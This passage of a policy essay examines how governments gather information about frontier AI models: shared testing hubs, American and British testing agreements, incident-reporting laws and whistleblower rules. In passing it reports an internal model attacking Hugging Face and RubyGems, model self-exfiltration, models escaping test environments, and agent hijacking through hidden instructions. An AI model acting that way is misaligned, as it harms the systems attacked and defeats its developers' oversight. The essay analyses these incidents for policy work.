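The agreement fails if the whole benefit of 20 goes to hospitals, because hospitals have no warnings about AI models to offer in return. Each member would lose 2 every time it shared a warning. Hospitals could in principle pay for warnings, but only if they knew there were warnings to buy. This problem is a better argument for a public role than any general doubt about companies' motives, and it applies to well-meaning companies too. The safe harbour and the duty both require a legislature or a public authority.

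### Illustration (b): 31 parties and one hub

A coordinator also reduces the number of agreements needed. Suppose that six developers, five government agencies and 20 infrastructure operators all want to exchange information, and that each pair needs an agreement on confidentiality and permitted uses. The 31 parties would need 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 agreements. If they all dealt with a separate hub instead, they would need only 31, and adding another party would take one new agreement rather than 31.

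A private hub saves the same 434 agreements as a public one, so the saving supports having a hub, whether government or a private body runs it.

How many agreements a hub saves depends on who would refuse to sign with it. If the five agencies won't trust a private hub with their information, the other 26 parties need 26 agreements with the hub, each agency needs its own agreement with each of those 26 parties, which makes 130, and the agencies need ten among themselves, for a total of 166. If the six developers refuse a public hub for fear of punishment, the same reasoning gives 25 + 150 + 15 = 190. Either refusal removes much of the saving.

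The second kind of refusal is a real possibility. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. A testing centre with no power to punish may therefore make a better hub than an enforcement agency. However, a thief who broke into any hub could find what all 31 parties had sent.

### What the American companies agreed to

The Commerce Department's testing centre is the closest thing to a public hub in the United States. On 5 May 2026, when it was still called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that these build on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The earlier partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to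 five companies. Amazon and Meta, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, were not among them.

Developers give the centre models before public release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its safeguards intact might refuse to help design a weapon, and the tester would learn that the refusal works but not whether the model contains the relevant knowledge. That knowledge matters if a user later finds a jailbreak or a thief copies the weights. Staff from other agencies may join the tests and give feedback through an interagency taskforce. The agreements also allow work in classified environments, where evaluators can use secret material, and further tests after release.

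By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is good evidence that companies will hand over valuable models without a legal order, though weaker evidence that the tests changed anything. NIST says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements" but names none, and the total doesn't show how many tests each company accepted or how much time the testers had.

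The companies have their own reasons to take part. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said testing helps the company stay ahead of misuse and build trust in its systems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. RUSI also suggests a commercial motive, because a company on good terms with the national security agencies may win contracts from them. It warns that without a common standard, developers negotiate separately, which leaves each one more exposed to pressure.

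The centre signed these agreements without a permanent legal basis from Congress. A draft bill of 16 June from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the centre's director establish a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but developers could still decline to sign an agreement.

Private evaluators may now see more of a developer's work than the government does. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model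 learns from rewards. CAISI's announcement does not mention source code or training data.

This strengthens the case for leaving much of the testing to private bodies. However, OpenAI chose the assessors and decides what they receive. It also said the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord, so the government, by convening the companies, had some part in giving private testers access to the laboratory.

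### What the British institute can see

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The EU AI Office has a right under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to do so. UK AISI has no comparable right if a developer refuses.

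A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. The institute had also tested Google's Gemini 3, and Microsoft signed an agreement with it at about the same time as its deal with CAISI. Outsiders can't easily tell how complete this access was. In January, a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same access as Google. Narayan replied for the government that it gives no running commentary on the models it tests (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

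In September Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, an important model, saying that only a set of American organisations had it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems first and called this the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

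The request seems to have concerned the order of testing rather than a permanent ban. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said conversations with the Americans had made him confident that the tests would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He did not list all the models, so it is unclear from the announcement whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

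The British case counts both for and against government coordination. The institute became skilled and trusted enough for companies to share unreleased models with it, as Winter and Bullock hope a public body will. But its voluntary agreements did not protect it when another government intervened. A legal right of access might have strengthened its position, but Anthropic would then have faced a British demand that conflicted with an American request, and only the two governments could have resolved that conflict.

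### Does capacity invite overuse?

Libertarians can object that a government that builds the capacity to inspect AI companies may start to use it where there is no need. Bullock (2026) compares this to an agency with a hammer that begins to see nails that aren't there, and admits that he can't promise this won't happen.

Winter and Bullock have two main replies. The first is that the measures they recommend, such as reporting requirements, evaluations and better hiring, give officials knowledge rather than power over companies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers because a government could turn them against its opponents. The second is that elected bodies, meaning Congress and the White House in the United States and the European Parliament in Europe, should supervise the agencies.

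The distinction between knowledge and power is mostly sound. The two harshest American actions against an AI company in 2026 used powers that already existed. The June directive relied on export controls. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its model's limits on autonomous weapons, a designation that a federal judge later called "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. Neither action required a testing centre, and an uninformed government could have taken both, though perhaps with less understanding of the consequences.

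But a government can also use what it learns to apply an existing power to a new target. A developer that voluntarily reports a jailbreak to one office may wonder whether another will use it as grounds for an export order. RUSI says of the June directive that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Winter and Bullock reasonably treat this danger as a matter of designing each measure well, but it also depends on the government's other powers.

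Their appeal to oversight is weaker. The White House is an odd safeguard against actions by the president's own administration, and legislators have struggled to see what the testing bodies do. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not publish the framework it finalised in August, the metrics it would use or the starting date. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for the framework's release. Congress had to ask why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports.

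British oversight had a smaller failure. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet UK AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute left the request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. The committee's chair complained to the institute in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that this was not how Parliament expected public bodies to behave. The dispute was over scheduling rather than an abuse of power, but it shows how little a committee can do when an agency is slow to answer.

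Bullock's better answer is that companies may come to want a capable government. If rapid progress in AI made the public suddenly demand regulation, officials who understood the models could target a particular danger, where others might restrict everything. The June directive makes that prospect easy to imagine. It also suggests that a company would want to know, before handing over a test result, which officials may act on it and for what purposes. A binding limit on use could give the company that assurance, which oversight after the fact can't.

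## The case for a legal duty to report

A company may agree to hand over a test result if officials promise to limit how they use it, but the company can still refuse. Supporters of reporting requirements think some information is too important for companies to be free to withhold. A government with only voluntary agreements can lose its access, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5.1. It also gets information only from the companies that sign, and in May 2026 Amazon and Meta were not among CAISI's partners.

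Even a company that signs a voluntary agreement usually decides which events the government needs to know about. This is the most serious weakness because it is the hardest to detect. An agency notices when a developer stops sending it models, but it can't tell when a developer has left an incident unreported. The California Legislature relied on a similar argument in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

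A legal duty replaces the company's judgement about what to report with a legal definition of an incident. If the definition is too narrow, the company can lawfully stay silent about something dangerous. Most of the dispute over the existing laws is therefore about what counts as an incident.

### The laws compared

SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The legislature then drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned from experts, and settled mainly for requiring publication and incident reports.

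New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a law, SB 315, which CalMatters describes as similar to California's.

In the EU, the duty applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means frontier developers. They can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. The table sets out the European, Californian and New York duties.

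| Law | Who reports | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | An event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
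| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to the underlying duty |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
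| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents"; the final version brought some key definitions into line with California's | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, for large developers |

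California sets a high threshold. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. If a foreign state copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably have nothing to report.

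New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but the gap between their deadlines may be more than 12 days because New York's period can start earlier. According to a detailed restatement of New York's act by IRMI, an insurance education company, the period can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. Suppose a developer finds strong signs of a reportable incident on 1 March but does not confirm it until 20 March. The report would be due in New York by 4 March. If "discovering" means confirming, it would not be due in California until 4 April.

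New York's legislators had to bargain with Governor Hochul over when companies must report AI safety incidents. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty that applied only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The legislature's version also covered threats a company believed were imminent.

The American penalties are small. A "large" developer in California has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. Suppose a company expects an honest report to cost it $10 million in lawsuits, and the state discovers one in four concealed incidents. By the reasoning of illustration (a), the fine would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper than concealment. Smaller frontier developers must report too, but the penalty clauses in both states apply only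 to large ones. The laws therefore depend heavily on companies' wish to obey them and on the embarrassment of being caught.

Both states also want to know about dangers before they cause an incident. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule itself, but one in New York needs the office's agreement. The duty covers only assessments that developers carry out, so those that assess their risks less thoroughly have less to report.

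### Planned changes and federal preemption

The incidents of summer 2026 showed how little SB 53 covers. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition that includes loss-of-control incidents such as the compromise of Hugging Face. The recommendations, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state set baseline safety standards and order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

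Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote two of the proposals for private regulators, was among the experts who advised on the recommendations. The recommendations combine independent testers with standards set by the state, so a legal duty to report need not replace private verification. California had already passed a law in 2026 creating a framework for independent verification organisations.

A federal statute could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to any that does. President Trump has tried to restrain the states by executive order, threatening to withhold federal broadband funding from those that don't comply, as Government Technology reported when Hochul first signed the New York act. Such an order puts pressure on states but doesn't repeal their laws. As of September 2026, no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News'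 *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

Both states have prepared for a federal standard. Their offices may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to their own, and developers may then follow the federal rules instead. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal government. These clauses could spare companies much duplicate reporting, but only once there is a federal standard to designate.

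### Whether the EU definition covers cyber attacks

The European duty appears broader than California's because it covers serious harm to one person and has no billion-dollar threshold. However, the EU wrote its definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses, and kept that definition when it later added rules for the general-purpose models inside those products. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains why this matters for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

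Nobody died in that attack, Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The only remaining ground for reporting it is serious harm to property. If "property" means physical objects, as it appears to in the rules for AI systems, models can break into another company's servers without causing a reportable incident.

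The European Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyber attacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, which means copying them out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice contains similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and says it will follow its own reading.

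Even the guidelines are ambiguous, because a breach "related to the model" might mean only an attack on the model. LawAI argues that the examples must also cover breaches that a model commits, since a model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker. It adds that the Code lists cyber offences by models among the risks developers must manage, and that the duty is meant to keep regulators informed of such risks.

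LawAI's reading fits the purpose of the law better. But a company's lawyers may prefer the narrower definition in the Act itself, especially if the company hasn't signed the Code. The Commission could reduce the doubt by amending its guidelines to explicitly mention near misses and attacks by models. A court could still disagree with the guidelines, so changing the Act would be safer.

How the AI Act applies to unreleased models is also disputed. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said that the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was not intended for release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved and went on sale during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's actions. That argument would not apply to an incident involving only internal models.

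OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but did not report an earlier attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain.

### Information the Commission can demand

Besides receiving incident reports, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model under Article 91 of the AI Act. A request must state its purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a time limit. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is the one listed for the Act in the table.

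The Commission's power to request information helps when it is unclear whether an event counts as a "serious incident". The Commission can ask how a model escaped its test environment without first proving that the escape was a serious incident. It can also ask about safeguards or test results when nothing has gone wrong.

But officials have to know roughly what to ask for. LawAI describes the problem as "unknown unknowns", dangers in a model that regulators have no information about. A reporting duty can alert them to these dangers, and they can then use a binding request to get the details. Californian law has no equally specific power to follow up on a report. A developer's report under SB 53 only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Amending it later is optional, and LawAI finds nothing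 in SB 53 that lets the Office of Emergency Services require a technical investigation.

### The federal rule that never took effect

The US government tried to create a reporting duty before any state did. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order instructed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to disclose their training activities, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests.

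In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces chip export controls, proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports from developers planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report every quarter. SB 53 later used the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model.

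Critics objected to the legal basis. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about industries that defence depends on, and the Biden administration argued that advanced AI was one of them. The critics replied that Congress had meant the act to secure supplies for national defence and hadn't authorised continuing supervision of commercial software. The objection is serious because a company may challenge a doubtful power in court as soon as a request becomes inconvenient, and a later president can drop the whole programme without asking Congress.

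Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the proposed rule never became final.

Accounts differ on whether American developers ever had a federal duty to report, because the government compelled reports for a time under the order, but the permanent quarterly rule never took effect. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had already used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results to the Commerce Department. A statute would have been harder to remove than an executive order.

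### An incident as a broken safety claim

All these laws try to list the harms that count. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) instead proposes using the developer's own safety claims as the standard. Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models.

Before publicly releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks to national security. The general claim rests on narrower ones. For example, a developer might argue that its model poses no unacceptable cyber threat because it can't help technically trained people who aren't security experts find and exploit a flaw. The evidence might be an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

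After release, an incident is any event that weakens a claim in the safety case. Suppose the developer discovers that an attacker is using the model to learn how to intercept communications at an electricity substation. The claim that the model couldn't help such a person now looks false, so the developer must report the incident even if the attack fails.

Near misses must therefore be reported too, as they are in other dangerous industries. In 2024, an American nuclear operator had to notify its regulator after a secondary containment structure was out of action for eight hours. The structure helps keep radiation in if a reactor core melts, but there had been no sign of a meltdown.

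Ortega's procedure has the following steps:

1. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.
2. If the danger continues, the agency coordinates the response, for example by warning electricity companies.
3. Once the danger has passed, the agency may investigate the cause. It can demand documents, records of what users typed and what the model produced, and some access to the model's internal workings.
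4. The agency can then require all relevant developers to change their safety and security procedures.

Ortega modelled the deadline on existing rules. American laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health when certain genetically engineered organisms escape containment. Nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity. California's 15-day deadline looks slow by comparison, but a nuclear operator can probably recognise a failed safety system faster than an AI developer can work out what thousands of users have been doing.

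The definition has clear advantages over a list of harms because developers do much of the thinking before an emergency and the reportable events change with each model. Ortega contrasts it with the OECD's definition of a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on call at night may not know whether an attack on a water plant meets that test.

However, the proposal rewards vague safety cases. A developer that makes 50 precise claims has far more ways to have an incident than one that makes three. Ortega recognizes this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would close the loophole but bring back some of the uncertainty he wanted to remove, because deciding whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk can be as hard as deciding whether harm is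 plausible. He also doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

He also limits the regime to models in public use, though he notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. After the Hugging Face attack, extending the regime to internal use looks essential.

The aviation precedent gives less support to Ortega's fourth step. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but can't regulate airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Ortega describes this division but proposes giving one agency both powers over AI. A single agency could act faster, but developers already hesitate to open their models to a regulator, and they may be less frank with an investigator who can also impose costly changes. An investigating body without that power seems better, provided it can publish recommendations or pass them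 to a regulator.

### Whistleblowers

A reporting duty doesn't help if managers decide that an event falls outside it and nobody else finds out. Employees can provide a check. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not prevent certain employees from disclosing dangers or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

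The second ground is broader than the company's own duty because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. An employee who learns that thieves have copied a dangerous model could tell the state attorney general even if the company had no duty to report the theft.

The protection is fairly strong for those who have it. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter, except any director the employee has accused.

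But these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger by chance may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but may not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. There may be many such dangers, because the threshold for incidents is so high. The rules also don't cover outside evaluators working inside the company, since they aren't employees.

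SB 53 also limits who can receive a report. A covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The law doesn't list journalists, other developers or even the Office of Emergency Services as recipients, though the attorney general may pass a report on to state agencies.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers more people than California's law, protecting contractors and former staff as well as current employees, whatever their job. But it concerns breaches of law, so someone who sees a lawful danger has a weaker claim to protection than a covered employee in California. Because the definition of a serious incident is disputed, an employee also may not know whether the company broke the law by failing to report one.

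Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would protect AI whistleblowers across the United States, including contractors. Such a law would be useful even without a federal reporting duty, because it would let staff tell the government about dangers their employer had lawfully kept secret.

### Burden, over-reporting and secrets

The existing American duties impose a light burden. They ask for a date, two explanations and whether the incident involved internal use, all of which a frontier developer can easily provide. Deciding whether an event qualifies takes more work, especially under several laws with different definitions and deadlines. One federal standard would reduce that work. Until then, a developer can simplify the process by meeting the shortest deadline that might apply and sending similar reports to every authority.

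Over-reporting is a better objection. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a broad duty would bury the serious cases. SB 53 is likely to produce too few reports for that to happen, but the warning could apply to the proposed replacements. LawAI wants California to require a report whenever a model gets round its developer's controls or carries out an autonomous cyber attack, even if no one is harmed. These events are easier to recognise than a "materially increased" risk. But the first condition, read literally, would cover every time a model escapes in an experiment designed to test whether it can, and developers may run thousands of these experiments.

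A sensible rule would exempt behaviour that an experiment was meant to produce and that stayed within the test, but would require the developer to report once the model reached a system outside it. The developer would have to report the Hugging Face attack, for example, but not a routine escape inside a sealed test.

LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and any other incident they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. This last category would cover events that lawmakers didn't foresee, but it would also let companies decide part of what to report, which the duty was supposed to prevent. It would still constrain them somewhat, because a company would struggle to deny that it thought an incident important if its staff had said so in writing at the time.

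Companies may also investigate less if every discovery could lead to a fine. Under the EU Code of Practice, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation does. For California, it proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. The two measures should be combined, because companies that can safely report what they know might still avoid looking for incidents.

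The objection about secrets applies most strongly to the states. California's reports go to an emergency services agency, and New York's go to an office inside its financial regulator. Both laws exempt the reports from public records requests and require the offices to limit access to reports about internal use. But exempting reports from disclosure doesn't make an office secure against foreign intelligence services.

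Incident reports currently contain little worth stealing, because a short description of an incident rarely explains how to repeat it. LawAI's amendments would change that by letting California's emergency agency compel records, examine the systems involved and receive detailed quarterly reports on dangerous capabilities. The added detail would make the information far more useful to the state, but also more useful to a thief. Before demanding it, California would need either technical staff and secure facilities, or an arrangement in which the state receives a short notice and a federal body that can already handle classified work receives the sensitive evidence. The second option would cost less, but it would work only if the federal government wanted the evidence and was willing to tell the state what it learned.

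## Whether governments should classify or publish what they learn

In June 2026 the US government moved towards keeping more of its sensitive evidence about AI models secret. President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The British government continued to publish similar results that summer, so the two countries can be roughly compared.

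### The case for classification

A cyber evaluation measures how useful a model would be to an attacker, so a full report can also help attackers. It shows which model is best at each stage of an attack, how much computing power to buy, and where the model gets stuck, so an attacker can do that step by hand. In biology, the test itself can be dangerous. A good set of questions covers the steps where an amateur trying to make a weapon would get stuck, so the questions alone would tell the amateur what to learn.

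Secrecy also protects what the government knows. If the NSA tests a model on the kind of system it expects a hostile state to attack, its choice of system reveals intelligence. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that knowing models' abilities early could help a government carry out cyber attacks as well as defend against them.

Publishing a report that should have stayed secret is harder to correct than withholding one that should have been published, because an agency can release a secret report later but can't take back one that thousands of people have downloaded. Officials who are unsure how dangerous a result is therefore have a reason to wait before publishing it.

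Testers also have a more ordinary reason to keep their questions private, which is that developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident, making a model look more capable than it is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests how large this effect might be. The Chinese model scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, about 12 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 41.7%, 19 points behind Opus. The tests set different tasks, so earlier exposure to the questions may not fully explain why the gap was wider on PortBench. But a government that relied on public tests could have overestimated how close GLM-5.2 was to the leading models.

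These arguments are good reasons to hide test questions, attack methods and targets. They are much weaker reasons to hide a score.

### The case for publication

Outsiders can spot problems in a published report. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Later the same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model on the same test. The difference is well outside the first report's stated error of 0.9 points, and the later assessment doesn't explain it. A change in the test settings is a more likely cause than a mistake, but outsiders can ask about the difference only because both figures are public.

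Publication also gives buyers and operators a common baseline. Developers choose which results to advertise, and Z.ai reported none on cyber attacks, safeguards or agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI system will read. CAISI tested all three. No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it was less resistant than American models to attacks that CAISI developed specially for it. A company considering GLM-5.2 for its email would want to know both facts. CAISI also described its settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's scores, which makes it easier for another laboratory to repeat the public tests.

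Publication also lets outsiders check whether the tester is doing its job. They can't judge the evaluations that CAISI keeps private, because they don't know how thorough the tests were or whether anyone acted on the results. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls and shares the data with the public. Unlike crash data, a full cyber evaluation might help someone attack a network, which justifies removing details from a report but not withholding all of it.

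### What the June order says

The White House's order of 2 June gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. They had to consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the commerce secretary. The order mentions NIST only in that role, and doesn't mention CAISI, which is part of NIST. The reference to NIST was a late addition, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

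The framework applies to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber abilities exceed a threshold that the NSA's director sets after consulting other officials. The order gives no figure for the threshold. It doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, so a model dangerous only in biology would fall outside the framework. The text isn't limited to American developers, but Semafor reported that unnamed people told Politico the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US companies.

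The government's window of up to 30 days ends before the developer gives a covered model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that need time to prepare their defences. The public may not get the model until well after that. The government and the developer choose the partners together. BGR Group reports that a draft from May allowed the government 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order doesn't set a period for a developer that releases its model directly to the public, as a developer of open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) might.

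The framework is formally voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. However, this doesn't restrict the government's other powers, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, which PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) called unprecedented. A developer may therefore volunteer partly because it fears the consequences of refusing.

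The order doesn't clearly specify who decides when agencies may share their classified assessments with developers and researchers. It also doesn't require anyone to stop publishing unclassified work.

### What CAISI published after the reported halt

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the administration had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the account, which names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The Journal reported growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. It also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so rivalry between agencies may have played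 a part. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

CAISI did not stop publishing completely, whatever officials told it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of the model on 8 July and released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they updated it on 12 August.

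In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, "has stopped publishing its research". This is wrong about July but may be roughly right about the autumn, since the Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last the centre published on a particular model. On 24 November NIST's page for the centre still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment under news, but the page omits the Kimi K3 assessment, so it isn't a complete record.

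FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre also contributed to DualChem, a chemistry test that the AI company Scale AI unveiled in late October. Scale, rather than the government, published the results.

Both July assessments examined Chinese models and included American models only for comparison. CAISI had already published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and of Kimi K2 Thinking that November. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST listed that evaluation in its news.

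Both July assessments came out before the order's 60-day deadline, when a pause tied to implementation should still have applied. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or the pause may have covered only models that companies submitted for confidential testing. Publishing tests of an open-weight model doesn't breach confidentiality with its developer. A finding that Chinese models trail American ones also suits an administration that wants the United States to lead in AI. No official has publicly explained the pattern, and two assessments are too few to establish the reason for it.

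Danger alone doesn't easily explain the pattern. Both assessments reported that a cheap Chinese model would help to develop cyber attacks, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release or monitor its users. An attacker could have learned of these capabilities by trying the models, so publication probably added little risk. But publishing many findings about American models on general sale would also add little risk.

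### Questions from Congress

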